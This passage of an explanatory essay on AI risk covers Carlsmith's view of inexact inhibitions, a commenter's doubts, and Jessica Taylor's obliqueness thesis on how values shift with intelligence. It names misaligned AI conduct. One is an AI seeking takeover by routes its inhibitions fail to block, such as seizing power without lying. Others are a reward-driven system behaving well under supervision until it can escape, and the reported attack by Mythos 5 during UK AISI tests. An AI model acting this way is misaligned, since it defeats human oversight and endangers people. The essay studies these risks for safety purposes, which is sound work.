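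The comparison with photographs weakens if the system is also pursuing a long-term goal, because it will then look for effective plans that its inhibition fails to rule out, much as an attacker looks for an image that a classifier gets wrong. If it won't lie, it may find a way to take over without saying anything it counts as a lie. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. In the formula, a system with many routes to power can choose the one with the lowest *I*. Carlsmith accepts that an inexact concept is a serious problem when it has to hold back another goal. He hopes that a system would pursue long-term outcomes only because its instructions required it. If its grasp of instructions then failed in a new situation, it might become less useful instead of more dangerous.

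A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubted that this would work. The commenter argued that training mostly rewards results, so the most capable part of the system will aim at results, and rules of conduct will remain superficial constraints for it to get around. Good behaviour under supervision would also be weak evidence, since a system that cared only about reward would behave well until it could escape.

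Mythos 5's attack during the UK AISI tests somewhat supports the commenter, because the model had an ordinary concept of harm but was not restrained by it. This suggests the strength of an inhibition during a task may matter more than how human-like it is. Carlsmith had hoped future systems could do a lot of useful safety work if they followed instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of late 2025, but that reliability may not carry over to agents working alone for hours.

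Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new case, and harder to rule out that it is only pretending to behave. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange drives to keep smarter-than-human systems from seizing power. He would accept doing so, if necessary, only for a short time, while earlier AIs helped people find a better way to build later ones.

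### Goals that change as a system gets smarter

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argues that greater intelligence changes what an agent values without determining it completely. The argument so far has instead assumed that training fixes a system's goal and intelligence then serves it. Taylor distinguishes two forms of the orthogonality thesis. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong form, which she rejects, is that pairing a goal with high intelligence is no harder than computing how to pursue that goal. She also rejects the opposite extreme, that all goals converge on one point as intelligence increases, a point that some people hope would be good.

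Some goals are unavailable to simpler minds. Taylor notes that an animal needs a sufficiently complex brain to have the values of a social animal, and that animals that can't do mathematics won't care about mathematical beauty. Learning can also change the concepts a goal depends on. People wanted things long before they knew any physics, and it isn't obvious how to translate all of those wants into a world of particles and fields. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method. A concept of honesty that matched ours in training could therefore become alien later, if the system came to understand minds and communication in terms that people don't have.

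No one knows how much intelligence constrains goals. Taylor suggests that values are only about 3 degrees away from full convergence, but admits it isn't clear what such a number would measure. A commenter guessed 60 degrees, and argued that the weak form of orthogonality holds despite Taylor's objections, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still reach any coherent goal by some route. The risk argument needs only the weak form for its first premise. Obliqueness matters more to the claim about training, because a developer who gave a system the right goal would also have to know how further learning would affect it.

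Another commenter argued that alignment matters as much as ever if superintelligences could still end up with different values, only some of which people would accept. Taylor disagreed because she thought people would have less influence over the outcome and no superintelligence could share existing human values exactly. She recommends accepting some change in values as intelligence grows and trying to limit the drift. But if even a small difference in values could lead to a future without people instead of one worth having, developers would still have good reason to care which goals a system starts with.
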